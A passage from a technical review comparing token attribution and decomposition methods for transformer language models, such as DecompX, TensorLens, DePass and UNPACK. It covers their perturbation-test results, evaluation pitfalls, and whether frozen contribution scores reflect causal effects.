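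DecompX also did best on accuracy. When only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest were kept, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next best decomposition method and 15.6 for the best gradient method. When the tokens it ranked highest were masked first, accuracy averaged 40.8% across the masking levels. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. Accuracy probably fell below that because the remaining words were often evidence against the original prediction.

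This points to a weakness in the comparison with gradients. Modarressi and colleagues scored each token by the L2 norm of its gradient vector, which has no sign. An unsigned score can rank "dull" right behind "superb", even though masking those two words changes the prediction less than masking "superb" and "acting". They defend the choice by citing an evaluation in which none of the usual ways to reduce a gradient vector to a score was consistently better than the others. But their test is still unfair to signed gradient scores because it leaves them out. Signed input × gradient on the frozen model would give the same scores as DecompX without biases, which reached 0.635 on SST-2. So the table shows that a signed score from the frozen model beats unsigned scores from the ordinary one.

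### Which parts of DecompX matter

To see where the improvement came from, Modarressi and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of DecompX | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without MLPs | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

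Leaving out the biases changes the AOPC little, and even raises it slightly on three tasks. Leaving out the MLPs lowers it by between 0.07 and 0.13, except on QNLI, where it lowers it by almost nothing.

The classification head matters most to DecompX's performance. Without it, the contribution vectors can't be projected onto a class, so the scores become the vectors' norms and lose their signs. On SST-2, DecompX then does worse than every other method in the first table, including GlobEnc. Much of its success on that task must therefore come from measuring how much each token supported one particular class.

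The ablations also test the idea behind the method, which is to pass whole vectors from layer to layer instead of multiplying shares by rollout. According to the paper, DecompX without the classification head and GlobEnc with MLPs differ only in this respect. The paper reports a clear benefit from passing vectors, although the AOPC rises on only three of the four datasets (by 0.058 on MNLI, 0.029 on HateXplain and 0.026 on QNLI) and falls by 0.038 on SST-2. The main advantage of vectors seems to be that, unlike rollout shares, they can later be projected on a class.

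### TensorLens and the attention aggregates

Atad and colleagues masked up to 30% of the input and measured the mean squared difference between the original final state and the new one. They report the area under the curve, where higher is better. The eight baselines pair four ways of combining attention within a layer, from plain attention weights to GlobEnc, with two ways of combining it across layers, rollout and averaging.

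| Model | Data | Input-output contraction | Norm contraction | Best attention aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | ImageNet images | above 0.82 | 0.66 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-base | IMDB film reviews | 0.158 | 0.101 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-base | IMDB film reviews | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M | IMDB film reviews | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

DeiT is an image classifier that treats patches of an image as tokens. The numbers can't be compared across rows because they depend on how long each model's state vectors are.

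The input-output contraction performs clearly best on all four models, but the test favors it because its scores are projections on the final state and the test measures how far that state moves. Neither the attention aggregates nor the norm contraction uses the final state, and the norm contraction's lead over the best attention aggregate is much smaller, only 0.004 on ModernBERT. Testing the predicted class's probability would have been more informative.

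The baselines include no gradient method, LRP or DecompX, so the test shows only that the full tensor is better than combinations of attention matrices. We don't yet know whether it ranks tokens better than the methods that came closest to it in earlier work. For class scores, the frozen gradient, LRP with fixed attention and TensorLens should rank tokens similarly, because they are nearly the same calculation.

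The advantage disappears on models that predict the next token. Atad and colleagues ran Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5 on Wikipedia text and measured the change in both the final state and the predicted token's probability. The ranges below cover TensorLens's three contractions and the variants of each kind of baseline.

| AOPC | TensorLens | Attention, averaged over layers | Attention, combined by rollout |
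|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.146–0.147 | 0.141–0.148 | 0.035–0.044 |
| Pico-570M | 0.128–0.129 | 0.125–0.129 | 0.019–0.067 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.141–0.143 | 0.133–0.144 | 0.023–0.028 |

A simple average of attention-based scores matches or slightly beats the complete tensor on all three models. On Phi-1.5 it also scores higher on the final-state measure, 0.934 to 0.892. Projecting on the predicted token, which helped DecompX a lot, makes almost no difference.

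Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction depends mainly on nearby words, which would make these tests less informative about the methods. If the last few tokens matter most, any ranking that puts them near the top will do well. Rollout's poor results fit this explanation, since its scores in left-to-right models favor the first tokens regardless of the text. The results for Gemma3-270M fit it too. That model also reads from left to right, but Atad and colleagues had trained it to judge the sentiment of whole reviews, and TensorLens was ahead again on that task. The obvious control would be to rank tokens by position alone, with the last token first. If that also scored about 0.14, we could learn nothing about attribution from the near ties.

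### DePass and target propagation on larger models

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13B-chat with two sets of prompts that have definite answers: Known_1000, which contains facts, and a set that tests indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt introduces two people, such as Eleanor and Deanna, and ends just before one of their names. For example, "Eleanor wanted to give a watermelon to" should be followed by "Deanna". They removed the selected tokens and joined the rest into a new prompt.

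According to Hong and colleagues' charts, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the answer's probability much more than masking those chosen by three gradient methods or three attention methods. Sufficiency was about the same for all methods, with the attention methods slightly ahead. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the test, since most methods keep the few essential tokens. Another likely reason is that the prompts are short. In their comparison of MLP rules on Llama-2-7B, keeping only the top tenth of the tokens lowered the answer's probability by about 98% under every rule. In a ten-token prompt, that leaves one token, which is not enough for the model to produce the answer.

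The ranking of methods mostly held on five smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families, but some of the baselines were very weak. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", rollout gave the start-of-text marker 0.35 and every word 0.13, so it didn't rank the words at all. Integrated gradients gave "capital" 0.84 and "France" 0.00, while DePass gave them 8.94 and 5.06. The comparison didn't include LRP, ALTI-Logit or DecompX.

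Jantsch and colleagues compared their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, with DePass, information flow routes and several gradient and attention methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Known_1000, the reading comprehension questions of SQuAD v2.0 and IMDb reviews, and their method had the highest faithfulness on all three. Since it needs only one backward pass, passing whole vectors through the model doesn't seem necessary to find the tokens behind one answer.

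### UNPACK, LRP and information flow routes

Chen and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 small with 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of English text. Their method, UNPACK, also gives credit to the queries and keys. They set the tokens' embeddings to zero one after another instead of deleting the tokens, and measured the area between the two probability curves.

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
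|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information flow routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK's lead of 0.001 over information flow routes is probably meaningless. The paper gives no error bars, and in a smaller test on 15 prompts, changing one of UNPACK's settings within its normal range made the area vary between 0.045 and 0.060 with no trend, which is much more than the lead. Information flow routes do notably well for a method whose scores have no sign and don't depend on the word being predicted.

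The result for CP-LRP matters more for the decompositions in this report because, with the rules described earlier, CP-LRP ranks tokens in the same order as a projection of frozen contribution vectors on the predicted word. It came last of the four methods, though far ahead of a random order. The linear rule for MLPs, which DecompX and TensorLens appear to use, also came last in Hong and colleagues' comparison. Two tests on left-to-right models therefore suggest that the simplest frozen decomposition produces a usable ranking but not the best one. The reason isn't clear. Whether a method credits the queries and keys can't fully explain the difference, because information flow routes don't credit them either. Large contributions that cancel between tokens may be part of the problem, since they can push an unimportant token to the top or bottom of the ranking.

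On harder tasks, the two kinds of LRP differed little. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies language models' failures on benchmarks for instruction following, programming, mathematics and tool use. For 60 randomly chosen failures, it tested whether perturbing the highest-scoring tokens repaired the output. This worked in every case with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which needed an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens respectively, but failed in some cases with the ordinary gradient. In one example, the model had broken a rule stated by the words "not allowed" and "commas". Both LRP methods ranked these words highly, but the gradient missed them.

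In almost every one of these studies, the method that the authors had developed or adopted ranked first. This can happen without cheating, because authors choose the models, the data, the measure and the versions of the competing methods, and each choice can favor the method they know best. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compared ALTI-Logit, LRP and two gradient methods in 2025 and released its dataset and code to provide a common basis for comparison, but the later studies described here used other data.

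### Masked texts are unlike real ones

A model that has only processed normal text may behave strangely when a third of the words are missing. Its prediction can change because the input is unusual, even if the model used no information from the missing words.

Modarressi and colleagues used BERT's mask token to reduce this problem, because BERT was trained to fill in such tokens during pretraining. This helps only partly, because about 15% of tokens were selected for prediction in pretraining, far fewer than the test masks at its higher levels, and fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment normally uses complete sentences. GPT-style models have no mask token. Deleting tokens, as Hong and colleagues did, changes the positions of the remaining ones and can make the prompt ungrammatical. Setting embeddings to zero, as Chen and colleagues did, preserves the positions but gives the model an input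 that doesn't correspond to any word.

One can also replace a token with another plausible word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing attribution method, ReAgent, that scores tokens this way, and a test could use the same replacements. The text stays natural, but the result depends on the new word. In "The capital of France is", replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the answer, but replacing it with "the French Republic" would not.

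Another solution is to train a new model on the shortened texts, so that they are no longer unusual for it. For their third measure, Modarressi and colleagues kept the top 20% of tokens for single sentences, or 40% for pairs, and trained a new BERT model on these fragments. On SST-2, the new model reached 92.2% accuracy with tokens chosen by DecompX, 88.3% with ALTI and 67.2% with input × gradient. The original model reached 92.89% on complete sentences.

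This solves the problem of odd inputs, but the choice of tokens can give away the answer. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", a signed method keeps "superb" when the original model predicted a positive review and "dull" when it predicted a negative one. The new model's task is then easy, even though the original model may have used both words. High accuracy therefore shows that the fragments contain the information needed for the label, but not that the original model relied on them.

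The simplest remedy is to compare the two masking orders with each other and with a random order, as Chen and colleagues did. Masking makes the input odd under all three orders, so the differences between their results depend mostly on which tokens are missing. The oddness still has some effect on these differences, because deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting an adjective.

### Small choices with large effects

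Chen and colleagues found that the details of the test can matter more than the choice between methods. A careless baseline can make a good method look worse than chance. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, and LRP divides this number among the tokens. When they used the target word's raw logit, the scores therefore mostly explained the large negative offset that all words share. The total was negative for 99.5% of the sentences, which reversed the ranking, and AttnLRP gave a positive area for only 6% of them. After they subtracted the vocabulary's average logit, as in the table above, AttnLRP gave a positive area for 99%.

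For the same reason, Chen and colleagues measured how masking changed the target's probability, although the original version of their protocol used the raw logit.

The choice of target words also affects how well a method scores. In ordinary text, two thirds of GPT-2's top predictions were line breaks and punctuation marks, and these became more likely as masking destroyed the context. A method that found the most important tokens would therefore have scored badly on them. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences for which the model predicted an alphabetic content word with a probability of at least 10%. Jantsch and colleagues took a related precaution against errors that arise when masking cuts off an unfinished sentence right before the target. Both filters make the results cleaner but less informative about how the methods perform on typical predictions.

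AOPC values from different studies aren't comparable for similar reasons. An AOPC of 0.15 is good if the best possible order lowers the model's probability by only 0.2 on average, but the same value could be poor on another model. Normalized AOPC (Edin and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by scaling the result between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve on that model. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order, which is possible only for short texts, so longer ones need an approximate search.

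### Tests of the scores themselves

A perturbation test depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 10, 1 and 0.1 give the same result as 3, 2 and 1. It can't show whether the scores add up to the logit, whether one token really contributed ten times as much as another, or whether a small negative score should have been a small positive one. This is why leaving out the biases hardly affected DecompX's results. Modarressi and colleagues included the biases to place the zero point correctly, so that the signs of the scores are meaningful, and their test isn't designed to check that.

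A measure called infidelity does use the values. Adapted to masking, it picks random sets $M$ of tokens, and compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in the output when those tokens are missing:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_M\left[\left(\sum_{k\in M}s_k-\big(z(X)-z(X_{\setminus M})\big)\right)^2\right].$$

If "superb" and "acting" have scores of 2 and 1, masking both should lower the logit by 3. If it falls by only 1, the squared error used to compute infidelity is 4. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports infidelity, normalized AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six language models, but on only seven prompts. Infidelity is a demanding test for a decomposition, because a decomposition divides up the computation that took place and isn't meant to predict what the model would compute without a token.

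Test results also depend on how many tokens are masked at once. Mohebbi and colleagues had evaluated value zeroing by comparing its scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. Modarressi and colleagues objected that this overlooks words that can stand in for each other. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both appear unimportant. Masking tokens cumulatively avoids this because the probability falls once both adjectives are gone, so a decomposition that gives both a high score does better on the test. When Modarressi and colleagues applied value zeroing with rollout to RoBERTa in their own cumulative tests, it did poorly. They acknowledge that differences in setup may have contributed, since they used fine-tuned classifiers and Mohebbi and colleagues had used models with prompts.

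### Tests that repair an error

Most of the problems above arise because damaging a text almost always makes a prediction less likely. Accidentally turning a wrong answer into the right one is much harder. The test in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* and an experiment by Hong and colleagues on misleading prompts both use this difference.

Adding a false statement to each question caused the model to give many more wrong answers. The probe for untruthful states was then used to choose tokens to mask, once with DePass and once with TACS. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models.

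| Model and dataset | No added statement | False statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-2-13B, CounterFact | 60.68 | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Llama-2-13B, TruthfulQA | 73.56 | 38.92 | 49.33 | 53.00 |
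| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

In tests of six models on two datasets, Hong and colleagues' masking did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were the Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA.

The first column is a rough ceiling, because masking the whole false statement would return the model to about that level. Llama-3.1-8B came within 1.5 percentage points of it on CounterFact, so DePass must have found most of the misleading tokens there. The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret because each question has only two possible answers. A model that guesses gets half the questions right, so masking can improve a score of 38.92% just by making the prompt confusing. The comparison doesn't include masking the same number of random tokens, which would show how much of the improvement comes from this confusion.

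## Does a large contribution mean the token caused the output?

A contribution vector measures what a token supplied to the output, given the attention weights the model used. Saying that a token caused an output usually means that a different token would have led to a different output. The two can differ because tokens also determine the attention weights, through the queries and keys, and a decomposition that holds those weights fixed leaves out this effect. Perturbation tests include it because they rerun the whole model, but they check only the order of the scores.

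### A word that decides where a head looks

Suppose a model reads "The food was good, the service was bad. Rate the food", and a single attention head at the last word determines the logit of "positive". The head's value-output map turns "good" into a push of +1 on that logit and "bad" into a push of −1. The final "food" has a zero value vector, and its embedding adds nothing to the logit through the residual connection. But its query matches "good" better than "bad", so the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, with practically nothing left for other words. The logit is

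$$0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot(-1)=0.8 .$$

The decomposition assigns 0.9 to "good", −0.1 to "bad" and 0 to the final word, "food". The decomposition is complete because these contributions add up to the logit, 0.8. If we replace "food" with "service", the weights on "good" and "bad" swap and the logit becomes −0.8. Changing the last word therefore changes the logit by 1.6, even though that word's contribution is 0 in both texts.

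The contributions of the other two words don't match the effect of removing them either. Without "good", softmax gives all the attention to "bad" and the logit falls to −1. This drop of 1.8 is twice the contribution of "good", because removing the word also shifts its attention weight to "bad".

The effect of the last word depends on what replaces it. Replacing it with "service" changes the logit by 1.6, a neutral word that leads to equal weights changes it by 0.8, and a synonym such as "meal" might not change it at all. Ordinary input × gradient, which accounts for changes in the attention weights, gives the final "food" 0.40 because it extrapolates from the slope at the current weights, where softmax is already fairly flat. The change in log probability that Oh and Schuler use doesn't capture this effect, because it subtracts contributions without recomputing the weights.

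### Attention that decides the answer in trained models

Anthropic researchers encountered this problem with attribution graphs, which trace how features (interpretable directions in the hidden states) influence one another and the model's output. The graphs hold the attention weights fixed, as a frozen forward pass does, to make these influences linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for many prompts this leaves out the most important part of the computation.

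One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3% to 10% of the heads, without changing the values. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

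In another example, the model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, features at "banana" contribute strongly to the intermediate features behind the answer, but through different heads. Some heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, and others when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a feature for yellow and added one for red, only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The color word acts much like the final "food" in the example above.

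To explain why a head attends to a position, they split the attention score instead of the head's output. If the normalized state at position $i$ is a sum of parts $u_{i,m}$, the score before softmax is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m\sum_n\big(W_Q\,u_{i,m}\big)\cdot\big(W_K\,u_{j,n}\big).$$

Each term pairs something at the query position with something at the key position. The terms sum exactly to the attention score if they include the biases and whatever the features don't capture. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, large terms involved "correct answer" features at the tokens of the right option.

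These terms can't simply be added to the token contributions, because each belongs to a pair and one still has to decide how to divide its effect between the two members. The attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions, because softmax normalizes across them. Kamath and colleagues can list negative terms, but still have to look for the important ones by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also describes a lack of good tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

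A very small model allows a direct comparison of the three routes into an attention head. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers, one head per layer and a vocabulary of eight tokens. It had to name whichever of two names did not appear twice. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, values or keys:

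| First-layer output removed from | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

The paper's abstract says the layers compose mainly through queries and keys, but the values mattered far more than the keys. A frozen decomposition would track the effect through the values and miss the effect through the queries, which was at least as important. The exact sizes of the drops in accuracy are less informative. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the subtraction pushed the model toward wrong answers as well as removing information.

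### How UNPACK credits queries and keys

UNPACK, the method by Chen and colleagues that also credits queries and keys, treats attention and MLPs as two versions of the same operation. In both, a set of scores determines how much of each stored vector the layer adds to the residual stream. The stored vectors are the values at the source positions for an attention head, and the neurons' output vectors for an MLP.

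The method has two stages. It begins by measuring how strongly each earlier component drives each later one. With the query held fixed, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum over the component outputs $c_{j,m}$ that make up the state at $j$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m\big(W_Q\hat{x}_i\big)\cdot\big(W_K\hat{c}_{j,m}\big).$$

Here $\hat{c}_{j,m}$ is the component normalized by the full state's scale. The inputs to an MLP's neurons split in the same way. UNPACK summarizes a component's contributions to the attention scores as a single number, their standard deviation across source positions, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. For an MLP, it uses the L2 norm across neurons because both positive and negative inputs matter.

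The other stage works backward from a word's logit. Each component starts with its direct logit attribution as credit. A head divides its credit among the source positions in proportion to what their weighted value vectors contributed. It then passes the credit to the earlier components that supplied the queries, keys and values, giving each of these branches a third. An MLP divides its credit among its neurons and then among the components that drove them. This continues until all the credit reaches the embeddings, where the sum at each position is the token's score. This stage also keeps the individual paths, labeled with the branch taken at every head.

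Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions can produce very large credits when the contributions nearly cancel. If two positions contributed 5 and −4.9, a credit of 1 would be split into 50 and −49, because each contribution is divided by their sum, 0.1. UNPACK therefore sets a floor on the denominator. When Chen and colleagues removed this floor in a test on 15 short texts, masking tokens in UNPACK's order gave a positive area between the two perturbation curves in only 53% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

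In the restaurant example, ignoring the floor, equal thirds give "good" 0.60, "bad" −0.07 and the final "food" 0.27. The scores still add up to 0.8, and the last word now gets some credit, but the size of that credit comes from the choice of one third. "Food" would get the same 0.27 if every possible last word led to the same attention weights, even though replacing it would then have no effect. UNPACK extends the description of the computation to the queries and keys, but it still doesn't measure what would happen if the input were different.

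### Comparing UNPACK with interventions

Chen and colleagues tested the first stage with knockouts on five Pythia models. They disconnected a component from the later attention layers or from the later MLPs and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The table shows the average rank correlation, among components of the same layer, between UNPACK's scores and this drop in performance.

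| Model | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Comparing components of the same layer is sensible, because they all have the same later layers to influence. The correlations are high, but vector length may explain part of them, since a component that writes a long vector tends to get a high score and also to leave a large gap when removed. The test doesn't evaluate the second stage, because it uses scores from before any credit flows backward. Neither the equal thirds nor the token scores affect the result.

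To test the backward stage, Chen and colleagues compared it with circuits that earlier researchers had found by intervention. The best known is Wang and colleagues' 2023 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice". Duplicate-token heads detect that "Bob" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, here Bob) carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they don't attend to "Bob". The name movers then copy "Alice". A method that treats attention as fixed would miss the crucial change in the queries.

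UNPACK can start from a head instead of a logit and rank the earlier heads that feed it. Over 100 prompts, it recovered the known connections:

| Connection | Branch | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Keys | 3 | 98% |

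Induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. "Found" means at least one head of the expected kind was among the 100 strongest upstream components.

These ranks exclude the first layer's heads and cover only the branch that Wang and colleagues had reported for each connection. With all branches and the first layer included, the best S-inhibition head typically ranks 15th among the inputs to a name mover. So the method is much better at confirming a suspected connection than at finding an unknown one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that early heads and MLPs have large totals because so many paths run through them.

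The results were similar but weaker for a second known circuit, which completes texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each of four published claims about which components feed which, at least one of the components named ranked in the top four when the first layer was excluded, and around tenth or better when it was included. The ranks of individual components varied widely. Of six heads that supposedly feed the MLP in the ninth layer, one ranked 2nd and another 31st.

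At the token level, UNPACK with all three branches ranked the right name highest on 51% to 97% of the prompts, depending on how it divided credit among values and neurons. With the key branch alone, it did so on 1% to 21%, so the key branch isn't enough. The comparison doesn't include the value branch alone, which is the route a frozen decomposition follows, so we can't tell how much the queries and keys add.

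A high score for "Alice" is also unsurprising when the correct output is a copy of "Alice". Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much credit each of the two occurrences of "Bob" got toward the prediction "Bob". In GPT-2 small, the first got 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second got 7.3%. In similar texts with no repeated name, a name in the second position got 23.9% toward predicting itself and 8.7% toward predicting a different name. The repeated "Bob" thus lost roughly all the extra credit that a name normally gets toward predicting itself. In Pythia-1.4B, the second "Bob" scored −39.6%, against +41.3% for the first. The two tokens are the same word, so the difference must come from how the model processed them.

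### Credit that stays when the task is gone

The texts without a repeated name are also a control for the heads, because the circuit has no repetition to detect in them and credit for the task should disappear. The table shows how much of the credit flowing into a group of heads came from particular earlier heads.

| Earlier head | Feeds | Share with repeated name | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
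| S-inhibition head | Name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| Duplicate-token head | S-inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Induction head | S-inhibition heads | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Previous-token head | Induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| First-layer head | Name movers | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| First-layer head | S-inhibition heads | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| First-layer head | Induction heads | 8.30% | 10.00% |

The first four are heads that earlier interventions had shown to play a role in the task, and they lost between 59% and 95% of their credit. The first-layer heads had much larger shares and kept them. Anyone who looked only for the largest contributions would have picked the heads least involved in the task.

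The first-layer heads still affect the output. In the knockout tests, removing early components from the MLPs' input did the most damage. Most likely, they do general processing that the model needs for any text. They matter for the prediction, but they don't explain why it was "Alice" and not "Bob". The split is imperfect, because two of the duplicate-token heads are in the first layer. When the repetition disappeared, one of these heads' share of the credit among the inputs to the name movers rose from 13.09% to 16.71%. It writes at every position, whether or not a name repeats.

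The same comparison would be useful for token scores. Even a large contribution from a token doesn't explain a behavior if the contribution stays the same in a matched text where the behavior is absent.

### Does the frozen model predict other inputs?

If the frozen forward pass remained accurate when the text changed, contributions would tell us about causes after all. The error bound that Atad and colleagues prove as Proposition 1 of the TensorLens paper addresses this. Because the frozen operator is exact on its own text, its error after the embeddings change by $\epsilon$ is

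$$\mathcal{T}_X(X+\epsilon)-\mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon)=\mathcal{T}_X\,\epsilon-\big(\mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon)-\mathcal{F}(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_X\,\epsilon$ leaves the biases out because they cancel. The length of a difference is at most the sum of the two lengths, so the error is at most $\lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert$ plus the size of the true change in the output. The bound therefore allows an error at least as large as the change one wants to predict. The same derivation works for any linear map, with any biases, that gives the right output on $X$. Even a map that is zero everywhere, with the whole output as its bias, satisfies the bound.

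Atad and colleagues also derive an upper bound on $\lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert$ by multiplying together a factor for each sublayer. For attention, the factor is one plus $\sqrt{n}$ times the summed norms of the value-output maps. With 128 tokens and 12 heads of norm 1, this factor is about 137 per layer, and its product over 12 layers is more than $10^{25}$. The factor for normalization also appears to contain an error. It divides by the smallest variance among the states, but normalization divides by the standard deviation, so the printed bound is too low when all the variances are above 1.

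They describe the tensor as a local approximation of the model and attribute the bound to standard first-order techniques. A first-order approximation uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of the model's actual derivatives, and its error shrinks faster than the change $\epsilon$. The frozen operator's error is approximately $(\mathcal{T}_X-J)\,\epsilon$, which shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

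The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows the difference. If we fix one factor of $x$ at 3, as the frozen pass fixes attention weights, we get the linear function $3x$. At $x=3$, this function has the correct value of 9, but its slope is 3 instead of 6.

| $x$ | True value | Frozen, $3x$ | Tangent, $6x-9$ | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.01 | 9.0601 | 9.03 | 9.06 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9 |
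| 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

The frozen function misses half of the effect of a small change, no matter how small the change is. With normalization, it can be less accurate than predicting no change. If we enlarge the final hidden state by 10%, normalization removes the increase and the logits stay practically the same. The frozen version still divides by the old scale, so it predicts that every logit, apart from its constant terms, grows by 10%.

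*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) adds the ordinary Jacobian to Golden's reconstruction test on real models. Multiplying the frozen model's Jacobian by the embeddings reproduces the output, but multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by them does not. The ordinary Jacobian instead predicts how the output changes when the embeddings change slightly, so each text has two different linear maps.

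### Relation decoding

Atad and colleagues also tested the frozen operator on new texts. Their experiment builds on work by Hernandez and colleagues, who in 2024 looked for linear maps from a subject to a related object, such as from "teacher" to "school" for the place where someone works. Hernandez and colleagues derived these maps from the Jacobian.

For each relation, Atad and colleagues computed the tensor and the biases for three example texts and averaged them. They then applied this average to the embeddings of texts with other subjects and checked how often its top prediction matched that of the real model, Pythia-1B. The relations covered facts, common sense and social biases. They averaged the results over six random splits into training and test examples.

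The averaged tensor matched the model more often than the Jacobian method on most relations. This is consistent with the earlier comparison with the tangent, because the tangent has an advantage only for small changes, and "teacher" and "doctor" are far apart as embeddings. In the last row of the table above, the frozen function is also closer to the true value than the tangent.

Both methods failed on some relations. When guessing a typical age from an occupation, they did about as well as random choice, which Atad and colleagues attributed to the limits of describing the model by a linear map. The setup was also fairly favorable to the tensor. All the texts for a relation had the same number of tokens, and the test kept only texts where the correct answer was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. To make the comparison fair, the Jacobian method had to start from the input embeddings,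 although its inventors designed it for hidden states in the middle of the model.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each of Hernandez and colleagues' maps to the subjects of every other relation. They conclude that the maps pick out broad properties that recur across relations, rather than each encoding one relation. They didn't test averaged tensors, but those could also pick out such broad properties.

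All the texts for a relation share a template, so the heads can probably attend to similar positions each time. The experiment doesn't cover replacements that redirect attention. In the restaurant example, averaging the operators for "food" and "service" gives "good" and "bad" a weight of 0.5 each. The averaged operator therefore predicts a logit of zero for both texts, but the real values are 0.8 and −0.8.

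### Describing a computation or changing it

A description of the computation that took place is useful even if it doesn't predict what would happen otherwise, partly because a component can contribute to an output that would have been the same without it. Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads before "Sally" disappeared, and they suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. An ordinary intervention on one of these heads would have shown little effect, wrongly suggesting that the head didn't contribute.

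A description also needs no replacement text. Once the rules for dividing neurons and biases are settled, a word's contribution has one value, while the effect of the final "food" was 1.6, 0.8 or zero depending on the word that replaced it. Interventions can also put a model into states it never reaches on real text, and they are slow. According to Chen and colleagues, patching methods need on the order of one forward pass per connection tested or per gradient step.

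Many practical questions, however, require an intervention. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model's advice on loans depends on the applicant's nationality. The model might use nationality only to decide which other parts of the application to attend to. Nationality could then have a contribution of zero in every application, and a frozen decomposition would not reveal the dependence. Changing the nationality and rerunning the model would. Chen and colleagues accept that UNPACK has the same limit, and leave the question of which connections are necessary to interventions.

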